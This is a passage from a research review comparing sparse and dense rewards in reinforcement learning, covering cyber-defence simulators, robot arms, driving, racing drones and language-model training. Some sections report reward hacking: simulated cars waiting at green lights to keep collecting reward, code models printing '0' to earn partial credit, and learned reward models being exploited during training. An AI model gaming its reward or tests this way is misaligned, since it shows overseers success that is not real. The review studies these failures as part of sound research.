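Several teams have trained the same kind of agent on the same task with different rewards and compared the results on a common score. In most of these experiments, the simpler or sparser reward produced better agents, provided they could earn it often enough to learn from it. However, nearly all the tests repeated the training conditions, so they measure how well an agent can learn its task from a given reward. Two studies also tested agents under changed conditions. Robot arms did better with a dense reward in one, while racing drones did better with a sparse reward in the other, although the drones being compared also differed in another aspect of their training.

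### Defending a chain of fifty computers

The largest comparison is the network-defence study by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026). Its main simulator, Yawning Titan, contains a chain of 2 to 50 computers. At each step the attacker takes over another computer with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network or restore a computer, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. The agents trained with PPO in 100-step episodes.

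The task score is the most computers the attacker controls at any moment in each step, so lower is better. The table gives the average score for chains of 50 computers, with the number of optimal runs out of 25 in brackets. The first three rewards are sparse and the last two are dense.

| Reward at each step | Decoys, attacker first | Decoys, defender first | No decoys, attacker first | No decoys, defender first |
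|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds nothing | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 0.90 (25) | 12.68 (2) |
| −1 if the attacker holds everything | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 19.72 (0) | 26.48 (0) |
| Both of these | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 0.90 (25) | 1.43 (3) |
| −1 per computer held | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 7.68 (2) | 8.30 (0) |
| −1 per computer held, plus action costs | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 6.36 (4) | 8.77 (0) |

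The 1.43 in the last column corrects the 14.31 printed in the study. Only 1.43 is consistent with the study's average of 5.30 for this reward across all orders of play.

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker takes a computer in 90% of steps before the defender can respond. Every agent rewarded for a clean network reached 0.90, with or without decoys, but none of the 50 dense-reward agents did when decoys were available.

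The optimal agents restored a computer at every step, which left the network clean at the end of each step. The same behaviour would have earned the simple dense reward's maximum of 0, so agents trained on that reward had the same goal but failed to learn a policy that would have maximised their own reward. The network's size contributed a lot to this failure, since in chains of ten computers 7 of the 25 agents learned an optimal policy with decoys and 12 did so without them.

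In a third version of the task, the order of moves varies, and the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. With 50 computers and decoys, agents trained on the combined sparse reward lost an average of 18 computers, compared with 27 for the clean-network reward and 31 and 32 for the two dense rewards. The best runs with the first two rewards scored 0.94, so their averages include both excellent defenders and agents that lost much of the network.

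In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) had already found that rewarding defenders for a clean network made them more effective than a typical dense reward did. The two studies come from the same team and use similar methods, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier result.

### Sparse rewards that agents earn often

The reward for a clean network is sparse in that few of the network's possible states earn it, but a good defender spends its time in those states. When the attacker moved first, the trained agents earned the reward on all 100 steps of an episode.

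Agents that lost a point only when the whole network had fallen did worst in every column, although their reward was also sparse. Bates and colleagues point out that as the defender improves, it loses the whole network less often and so has less to learn from. Sparsity alone therefore can't explain why the other two sparse rewards succeeded.

The last column of the table covers the case where a clean network is hard to achieve. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker usually holds a computer at the end of the step, however well the defender plays. The network stays clean only when the attacker does nothing, which happens in about 10% of steps. In this case, the agents rewarded only for a clean network lost more computers than either dense-reward group.

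The results with DQN also depended on the order of moves. Averaged over all network sizes, DQN agents with decoys did best on the simple dense reward when they moved first, losing 0.77 computers compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two better sparse rewards. The sparse rewards did better in the other two orders.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar question with robot arms. In their simulated task, a two-link arm has to move its fingertip to a target. They compared three rewards:

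| Reward | At each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

The researchers trained 30 agents with SAC on each reward, for both a large and a small target. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less evenly than the guided ones, but once trained, they reached the large target about three times as fast and the small one about twice as fast. On the small target, they even outscored the guided agents on the guiding reward.

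It is unclear how much of this improvement came from removing the distance reward. The minimum-time agents also had to come almost to a stop before their episode ended, and they weren't trained on what to do afterwards. The contact reward gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same episode length as the guiding reward and doesn't require agents to stop. Agents trained on the contact reward scored about as well on it as the guided agents, or slightly better, but worse than the minimum-time agents. So the rule for ending an episode may have mattered more than the density of the reward.

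Vasan and colleagues could predict whether a minimum-time task was learnable from how often an untrained arm hit the target by chance. They adjusted the time limit, aiming for at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. One real arm averaged 13 hits when it restarted every 6 seconds but only about 8 when it restarted every 30 seconds. With suitable limits, four real robots learned to reach targets from camera images after one to four and a half hours of experience. The team also tried a guiding reward on two real arms, and the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the policies trained with it.

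Sparse rewards sometimes slow training without improving performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, the crystal-turning agents learned more slowly with a constant step penalty than with a dense reward, but performed equally well in the end. Both results are averages over five seeds.

### Settings that change the winner

The rewards in the network study differ in sign and size as well as density. Bates and colleagues tested the effect of sign by subtracting 1 from the clean-network reward at every step, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state earned −1. In chains of ten computers with the attacker moving first, all 25 runs were still optimal. When the defender moved first without decoys, the number of optimal runs rose from 10 to 20. The sparse reward therefore did not have to be positive to succeed.

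The altered reward subtracts 1 if the attacker holds any computers, while the simple dense reward subtracts 1 for each computer the attacker holds. With ten computers, no decoys and the attacker moving first, the altered reward led to 25 optimal runs and the simple dense reward led to 12. One explanation is that the dense reward encouraged agents to settle for a partly defended network by giving them partial credit for it.

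The size of the penalties is another possible cause. The dense reward can fall to −10 per step in this network and −50 in the largest, while the altered sparse reward never goes below −1. All the agents used the learning algorithm's default settings, which may suit small rewards better. Dividing the dense reward by the number of computers would distinguish the two explanations, but the study includes no such test.

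The size of the reward affects the study's measure of stability during training. Bates and colleagues removed the upward trend from each agent's reward over time, then calculated the interquartile range of the remaining fluctuations. This range is in the units of the reward, so multiplying a reward by 20 would make training look 20 times less stable even if the agent behaved exactly the same.

With decoys, the three sparse rewards scored between 0.08 and 0.11 thousandths on this measure, and the dense rewards scored 2.33 and 2.45. The reward that punished only total defeat scored 0.09 even though its agents mostly failed to learn, so these figures do not show that sparse rewards made learning steadier.

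On the team's standardised measure of variation between runs, the clean-network reward and the simple dense reward tied at 0.12. But the formula divides each run's result by a standard deviation, and if that is the standard deviation of the same runs, it cancels much of the variation the measure is supposed to capture. The number of optimal runs is better evidence of reliable training because it does not depend on the units of the reward.

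A change in one training setting reversed the result entirely in a driving experiment. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained cars with PPO in CARLA, a driving simulator. They took a complex reward from an earlier system called Roach, which adds up separate terms for the car's speed, position and orientation. A rule-based planner calculates the desired values. Their simpler alternative is

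$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each factor $p_t$ is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it is lower. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode, and $T$ subtracts 1.

The experiments also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over for each update. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over five seeds, of the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

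| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

A team that tried only one size would have chosen the complex reward at the smaller size and the simple reward at the larger. With each reward at its better setting, the simple one leads by 4 points, which is little more than one standard error of the difference.

Performance with the complex reward collapsed at the larger size because the agents did not learn the task within the training budget. On many routes the cars did not drive, because standing still already earned good position and orientation rewards. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. With the same reward, some cars also learned to wait at green lights, since stopping at a red light earned the full reward for speed and the next red light always came soon.

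The simple reward closes this loophole because an agent can earn at most 100 points for completing a route. It also let Jaeger and colleagues scale training to 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which raised the score to 64 over three seeds. They did not train agents with the complex reward at that scale.

The simple reward isn't sparse, because the car earns something at every step in which it moves along the route. This experiment therefore supports simple, well-aligned rewards more than infrequent ones. The cars also drove in the same towns in training and testing, and Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate new towns. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), a later driving study, nevertheless discusses these results and those of Vasan and colleagues as evidence on generalisation.

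### A better average and a worse worst case

Bates and colleagues repeated their comparison in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulation of a company network. The network has 13 computers divided among a user zone, an enterprise zone and an operational zone, which contains the server that the attacker tries to disrupt. The defender has 145 possible actions. The simulator's standard dense reward subtracts 10 when the attacker disrupts the server, 1 for each restoration, and at most 1 for a compromised computer.

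| Reward | Computers lost, average | Computers lost, worst 5% | Server disruptions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| −1 for a server disruption | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Both of these | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Standard dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The clean-network reward had the best average, but its lead over the dense reward was small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of cases, the dense-reward agents lost about a third fewer computers than the clean-network agents. DQN agents showed the same pattern, averaging 1.48 with the clean-network reward and 1.57 with the dense reward, with worst-case figures of 2.97 and 2.32 respectively. The study's general conclusion that suitable sparse rewards lead to lower-risk policies fits most of the Yawning Titan results but not these.

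Which agent is better depends on what the organisation most needs to protect. The clean-network agents mostly confined the attacker to user machines, where it gained privileged access about 21 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times on enterprise machines. Against agents trained with the standard reward, it gained access 4 times on user machines and 22 times on enterprise machines. But the clean-network agents let the attacker disrupt the server about nine times as often, and the task score gives the server no more weight than any other computer.

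Bates and colleagues also rescored the agents with the standard reward. The agents trained on it had the best mean, −0.99 per step against −1.37 for the clean-network agents, but the clean-network agents had the better median, −0.97 against −1.09. The researchers attribute the sparse agents' lower mean to occasional server disruptions. The disruption counts fit this explanation poorly, because agents trained with the combined sparse reward allowed about nine times as many disruptions as the clean-network agents but had a higher mean, −1.01.

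The study also reports that agents trained with sparse rewards used penalized actions sparingly, even when the penalty was removed. In MiniCAGE, the clean-network agents restored computers 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for agents with the standard reward. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, however, the clean-network agents restored computers 100 times per episode, compared with 81 for agents penalized for each restoration. If restoring a computer interrupts someone's work, the optimal agents in that simulator may be too disruptive to use.

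None of these tests changed the network, the attacker's strategy or the order of moves after training. The worst 5% therefore reflects bad luck under the same conditions the agents trained in. Both simulators would allow simple robustness tests with frozen policies. For example, agents that trained with the attacker moving first could be tested with the order reversed, and MiniCAGE includes a second type of attacker that the study did not use.

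### Racing drones that have to turn back

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones to fly through a series of gates. They combined two kinds of reward with training alone or against an opponent, giving four types of agent. With the dense reward, a drone scores for each bit of distance it gains towards the next gate.

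The sparse reward gives 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also includes terms for crashes and for the drone's rotation commands. A drone collects gate rewards six times per lap, so this is closer to a milestone reward than to one given only at the finish, although the researchers describe it as a reward for winning.

The drones raced on a figure-of-eight track and a more complex one, with and without obstacles. The table shows how often drones that trained alone completed three laps, out of 50 attempts.

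| Track | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-of-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-of-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

Without obstacles, the dense reward produced faster drones. They took 4.76 seconds per lap on the figure-of-eight track, compared with 5.29 for the sparse reward, and 5.68 seconds on the complex track, compared with 6.42.

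The obstacles forced the drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the dense reward's failure to this, because the drone loses reward for every metre it retreats. But if we ignore discounting, the drone regains the same amount when it returns, so the detour doesn't reduce its total reward. The difficulty is finding the route, as in Trott and colleagues' maze.

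The obstacles were also present during training, so a score of 0% means the drone never learned the course. It doesn't measure how well a trained drone handles obstacles it hasn't seen. The 50 attempts varied the drone's starting position but not its training seed, so part of the gap between 98% and 0% could be due to luck in training.

The sparse-reward drones improved considerably when they trained against an opponent, winning 91% of their simulated races on average and succeeding on both tracks with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that competition led the drones to discover a wider range of behaviour. The dense-reward drones gained little from training against an opponent, even with an extra reward for overtaking, and still failed when there were obstacles.

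### From the simulator to a real track

Pasumarti and colleagues then flew the drones on real tracks without further training, which does test robustness. They compared drones trained alone on the dense reward with drones trained against an opponent on the sparse one. Neither type had crashed in simulation on the tracks used for this comparison, so a difference in basic competence is less likely to explain the result here than in most of these studies.

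On the real figure-of-eight track, the average speed of the dense-reward drones differed from its simulated value by 0.76 metres per second. The gap was 0.43 metres per second for the sparse-reward drones, which also crashed less often. The comparison is based on three races of three laps for each track.

This comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the opponent, because the two types of drone differed in both. An opponent that gets in the way also varies the conditions a drone meets in training, which the researchers suspect helped with the transfer to reality. If so, the sparse reward may have contributed little.

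Drones trained with an opponent and a dense reward transferred badly and consistently lost real races, so an opponent alone was not enough. But these drones had often been weaker in simulation too. With obstacles on the real figure-of-eight track, only drones trained with both the sparse reward and an opponent finished the course. Drones trained with the sparse reward alone had achieved 98% on that track in simulation, which suggests that competition was also important.

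On the real track, the drones trained competitively with sparse rewards showed a weakness against unfamiliar opponents. They beat the drones trained alone with dense rewards in direct races, but both types had the same average win rate across all opponents because the sparse-reward drones had three draws against dense-reward drones that had trained with an opponent. Those opponents flew so erratically that the sparse-reward drone crashed twice while clearly in the lead and once at the start.

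### Moved cameras and objects

The best evidence for dense rewards comes from *SA-VLA*. Its robot arm is controlled by a large model that had already learned from demonstrations to follow written instructions. The researchers trained the model further with PPO and tested it with the camera moved or the starting arrangement changed. The sparse version rewarded only success. The dense version also rewarded progress, measured by distance, as the gripper approached the object, then as the object approached its destination, and finally as the gripper moved away.

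| Version of the model | Success under changed conditions |
|---|---|
| Original, no reinforcement learning | 81.00% |
| With added spatial information, no reinforcement learning | 83.25% |
| The same, after training with the sparse reward | 77.50% |
| The same, after training with the dense reward | 83.00% |
| The same, with the dense reward and guided exploration | 83.75% |

Training with the dense reward produced a success rate 5.5 percentage points higher than training with the sparse reward. But the model with spatial information had already succeeded 83.25% of the time before any reinforcement learning. Training with the sparse reward appears to have damaged this ability, and the dense reward mostly prevented the damage but did not make the arm noticeably more robust than before.

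The paper attributes the damage to updates that reinforced accidental visual cues and overwrote what the model had learned about space. This explanation is plausible, and it differs from the usual problem with sparse rewards, where the agent has not yet learned its task. It also means the result may not apply to agents trained from scratch.

The evidence for a difference of this size is thin. Each setting had two seeds, with 400 test episodes per seed, which leaves a sampling error of 2 to 3 percentage points on the difference even before accounting for variation between training runs. Training stopped after a fixed 100 steps, and the paper does not show that the sparse-reward models had finished learning by then. They might have recovered or deteriorated further with more training.

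The models were also trained on examples with the same kinds of camera and position changes as the test, so the comparison partly measures how well they learned from those examples. The paper also reports learning curves for models trained without such examples, but the final scores in the table all come from models that were trained with them or had no reinforcement learning at all.

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) also report a favourable result for dense rewards, in a task where several agents navigate a shared grid. Their program learns a dense reward by comparing past attempts and predicting which one the sparse reward would rank higher. With this reward, the agents learned faster and also coped with unseen environments, though, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, success on new maps may mostly reflect better learning. When the agents explored too little, they sometimes moved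 back and forth repeatedly, and the learned reward then reinforced this behaviour.

### Which results are about robustness?

The table sorts the main comparisons by what changed between training and testing.

| Comparison | Change after training | Reward that did better | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of computers | None | Sparse, if the agent could earn it often | Learnability |
| Company network | None | Sparse on average, dense in the worst 5% | Learnability, and risk in familiar conditions |
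| Reaching with an arm | Longer episodes in simulation | Minimum-time | Learnability |
| Driving | None in the choice of towns | Depended on the mini-batch size | Learnability |
| Drones with obstacles | Starting positions | Sparse on one track, neither on the other | Learnability |
| Real drones | Simulation to reality | Sparse, combined with competition | Robustness, but not of the reward alone |
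| Robot arm with moved cameras | Views and starting arrangements, with similar examples in training | Dense | Partly robustness |

Park and colleagues' tests with new wall textures and a new goal belong with the last two rows, but their sparse-to-dense agents were already ahead in familiar conditions. The real drone flights come closest to a fair test, because both types of drone flew without failures in simulation. Repeating those flights with drones trained alone on the sparse reward would show how much of the smaller speed gap came from the reward.

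## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Developers of language models face the same choice between rewarding only a correct final answer and also rewarding the steps that lead to it. The results resemble those for robots and games. Rewarding only the answer works well when the model already succeeds sometimes, and extra rewards help mainly on long tasks, provided they measure progress accurately. There is less evidence on how the choice affects models when conditions change.

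### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. During pretraining, which comes before any reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, uses an algorithm called GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

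$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 each, while the rest get 0, a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a sound step in a wrong answer also becomes less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

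Rewards for reasoning include outcome rewards and process rewards (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An outcome reward is sparse because it depends only on whether a checker accepts the final answer. A process reward is dense because it adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Partial credit, such as rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes, lies between the two. So does a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, partial credit reduces spatial sparsity, because more answers earn something, but not temporal sparsity if the reward still comes only at the end.

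Pretraining eases the exploration problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, solved 15.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of that training and 77.9% at the end. A model that chose its tokens at random would practically never solve one. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is 93% when $p$ is 15.6%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. Pretraining thus provides much of the help that shaping gives an agent starting from nothing, but the hardest problems still rarely yield a reward.

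### Why DeepSeek didn't score the steps

A process reward model is a separate model that scores a language model's reasoning steps. Early ones learned from ratings of individual steps by people or AI systems. Many later ones estimate how likely the language model is to succeed from each point, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) explains. Suppose the language model continues a half-finished solution eight times and succeeds in six. After one more step, only two of eight continuations succeed. The estimated chance of success has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so the designer could score that step −0.5.

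Rewarding the change in the estimate resembles potential-based shaping, because gains and losses along the way cancel. Adding up scores for good steps lacks this property. If every plausible step earns 0.9, a ten-step answer earns 9 and a five-step answer earns 4.5, so the model can earn more by padding its answers.

A process reward model also makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and badly calibrated, whereas an outcome reward is hard to cheat if its checker is trustworthy. DeepSeek found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them would have required a lot of computing power. So for reasoning problems, it used fixed rules to check that answers were correct and in the required format.

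DeepSeek's report also describes a failed early attempt at process rewards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company gave two further reasons for abandoning it: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

The objection about reward hacking applies to learned rewards, whether dense or sparse. DeepSeek avoided learned models even for scoring final answers to reasoning problems. It later used learned rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1's success shows that outcome rewards can be enough for reasoning, but not that accurate step rewards would have done worse.

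Replacing the learned scorer with rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many process rewards, including rule-based checks of intermediate values and scores from another language model. None gave a useful learning signal for any of the three model sizes on either dataset. Plausible rewards also had to be very different for linear algebra and logical inference.

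### Partial credit for programs

Making rewards denser is simpler in programming, because automatic tests can measure how much of a task a program gets right. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward given only if a program passes every test with one equal to the share of tests it passes. Training lasted 768 steps, with all other settings kept the same.

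They measured the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem solved in 4 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 73%. The table shows the averages over 403 test problems. RLOO is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation.

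| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all tests | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all tests | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these settings but did not lead to a better final model. Partial credit also gave a lower pass@16 in all four settings, though only by about seven to nine problems out of 403. The four comparisons share the same test problems, so they are not independent.

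A program that passes more tests isn't always closer to being correct. In one example, a program with an unworkable method passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it received a higher reward than a program with a better method and a fixable mistake. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which the model had written no fully correct program. In 57% of them, training made at least one program with a bad approach more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely. Another language model classified which programs were nearly correct, so the exact share is uncertain. The pattern resembles the dead end in the five-by-five grid, where an agent could get closer to the goal without being any closer to finding a route.

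Starting with partial credit and switching to the all-tests reward after a third of training did not help much either. On the first model, this schedule reached a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.8%, almost the same as with the all-tests reward throughout.

Partial credit can also teach models to exploit the reward. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave wrong output, and 1 for programs that passed every test. Some of the resulting programs just printed "0" without attempting the problem. A model that would solve a problem 10% of the time and otherwise write programs that crash would earn 0.1 on average, but it would earn 0.2 by printing a wrong answer of "0" every time. No learned reward model was involved, which shows that fixed rules can be exploited too.

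Better partial credit might avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that simple counts of passed tests mislead training, and proposes weighting tests by difficulty. But Li and colleagues tried this with a different formula, and their model did no better than with the all-tests reward.

### Do outcome rewards narrow the range of solutions?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. For example, a pretrained model that solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts might, after reinforcement learning, always solve six of them and never solve the other four.

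| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 56% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with outcome rewards did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

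Part of the cause may be that trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only some of the narrowing.

One reply is that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty, and a model may reach some of these given enough attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts.

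Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues checked by hand each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. They found the same narrowing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

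*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve instead of expanding it. It notes that some researchers expect larger gains in areas where pretraining left the model weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the exploration problem and proposes a curriculum that gives training some structure before the reward becomes informative.

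Narrowing also seems to depend on the task. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over many turns, such as by writing a program, seeing the test results and revising it. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128.

These studies compare trained models with their base models, so they don't show that outcome rewards narrow a model more than process rewards would. Li and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing this, and the model trained with the denser reward had a slightly lower pass@16. Pass@k also misses some kinds of variety. A model that solves every problem in exactly one way has a perfect pass@k, but it may have no alternative when that way stops working.

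### Rewards for each turn of an agent's work

Outcome rewards become less informative as tasks get longer. An agent that searches the web might make 40 useful tool calls and then misread the last page. With GRPO and an outcome reward, all 40 calls become less likely along with the mistake. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each turn contributed. Part of its reward telescopes across redundant tool calls, much like potential-based shaping, so the agent can't accumulate that part by making pointless searches. Agents trained this way improved earlier and learned faster, and their search skills transferred to benchmarks on the open web. That transfer is evidence of robustness only if it exceeds what their better training performance would explain.

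Designers can score turns in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes search agents that receive a reward after each round of searching and another for the final answer. MT-GRPO credits early turns for both their own quality and the eventual result, and later turns mainly for the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, reports that matching the type of reward to the type of action worked significantly better than using only automatic checks or only a language model's judgement. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from choosing a reliable measure for each action, not just from scoring more actions.

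A similar argument applies when the agent has to find evidence in a long text. *LongRLVR* rewards the model for selecting the right passages as well as for its answer. Its mathematical analysis shows that the learning signal for finding evidence shrinks exponentially when only the answer is rewarded. Adding the passage reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 73.17 to 88.90 on one set of questions about long texts and from 39.8 to 46.5 on another benchmark. This reward doesn't depend on a learned judge, because the correct passages are known in training, but it does give the model information that an answer-only reward leaves out.

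### New tasks and tighter limits

Few experiments seem to vary only the reward and then test the models on reworded problems, with different tools or in a new domain. The document-reconstruction experiment from the first section is a partial exception, because it trained models on one task and tested them on others.

In training, the models had to put between two and eight missing passages back into a long document. They were then tested on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks such as answering questions and tracking the values of variables. Training with partial credit for partly correct reconstructions raised a Llama model's average score from 58.76 to 67.12 and a Qwen model's from 68.86 to 72.20. Rewarding only exact matches worked about as well for the Llama model but much worse for the Qwen model.

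The researchers suspect that exact matches were too rare for stable training. Eight passages can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but training began with two passages, where a random guess is right half the time. The rarity of exact matches also does not explain why only one of the models was affected.

The Qwen model's poor result with exact matches may partly reflect its sensitivity to any change in training. In another experiment, apparently with partial credit, the researchers trained both models on smaller sets of documents that always had the same number of missing passages. The Qwen model's RULER score fell to between 64.69 and 65.83, below its score before training, while the Llama model still improved to about 64. If the Qwen model also learned the reconstruction task less well from exact matches, its lower RULER score is evidence of worse learning, not necessarily of less robustness.

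Zhu and colleagues tested a different change by reducing the number of turns an agent could take. In one of their tasks, FrozenLake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The table shows pass@8 for a 4-billion-parameter model on maps it had not seen in training. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. All the trained agents in the table received the same kind of reward, for success.

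| Training | A quarter of the turns | All 70 turns | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3% | 61.6% | 0.49 |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 72.4% | 0.40 |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 76.5% | 0.50 |
| PPO | 38.5% | 80.0% | 0.48 |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6% | 73.5% | 0.51 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the agent when it had plenty of turns but made it slightly worse when it had few. One likely reason is that the outcome reward was the same for direct and long routes, as long as the agent finished within 70 turns. Even a perfect agent would have a retention below 1, because some maps are impossible to finish with so few turns as the tighter limit allowed.

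The researchers also trained agents with a process reward based on the exact value of each move, which they could calculate for this simple game. These agents coped much better with tight limits than agents trained with GRPO on success alone. That supports dense rewards, but exact values are rarely available. On a tool-use benchmark where they were unavailable, GiGPO and PPO gave no clear advantage under tight limits. Scores from a strong language model were not consistently good enough to replace the exact values.

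Outcome rewards made agents better at recovering from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues inserted an error partway through a task and let the agents carry on. In FrozenLake, agents trained with GRPO then succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. In programming, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. In ordinary situations, however, the trained agents' individual actions were no better on average than the base model's. The agents had become better at repairing errors but not at avoiding them, which may be why they needed more turns.

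Varying the turn limit during training was a simpler remedy than changing the reward. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three algorithms, it raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the usual turns, and didn't reduce average performance when they had the full number. These agents had practised with short limits, so the test was familiar to them.

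## How can a test tell robustness from a difference in training?

An agent can outperform another under changed conditions because it learned its task better, or because it practised something close to the test, as the language models trained with varied turn limits did. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they can attribute the advantage to the reward, and published comparisons rarely rule out more than one or two.

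### What can pass for robustness

A higher training score is the most common false sign of robustness, and dividing the test score by the training score doesn't correct for it. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of its training routes and another on 60%, perhaps because the second learns more slowly and its training stopped too soon. If each test route is as hard as two training routes in a row, the agents succeed on 81% (0.9²) and 36% (0.6²) of the test routes. The first agent therefore keeps 90% of its training score and the second keeps 60%, although neither has any special ability to handle change.

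Visiting more states during training is a source of robustness, but the reward may not be why an agent visited more of them. A stronger exploration bonus or a longer training run also widens an agent's coverage of its environment.

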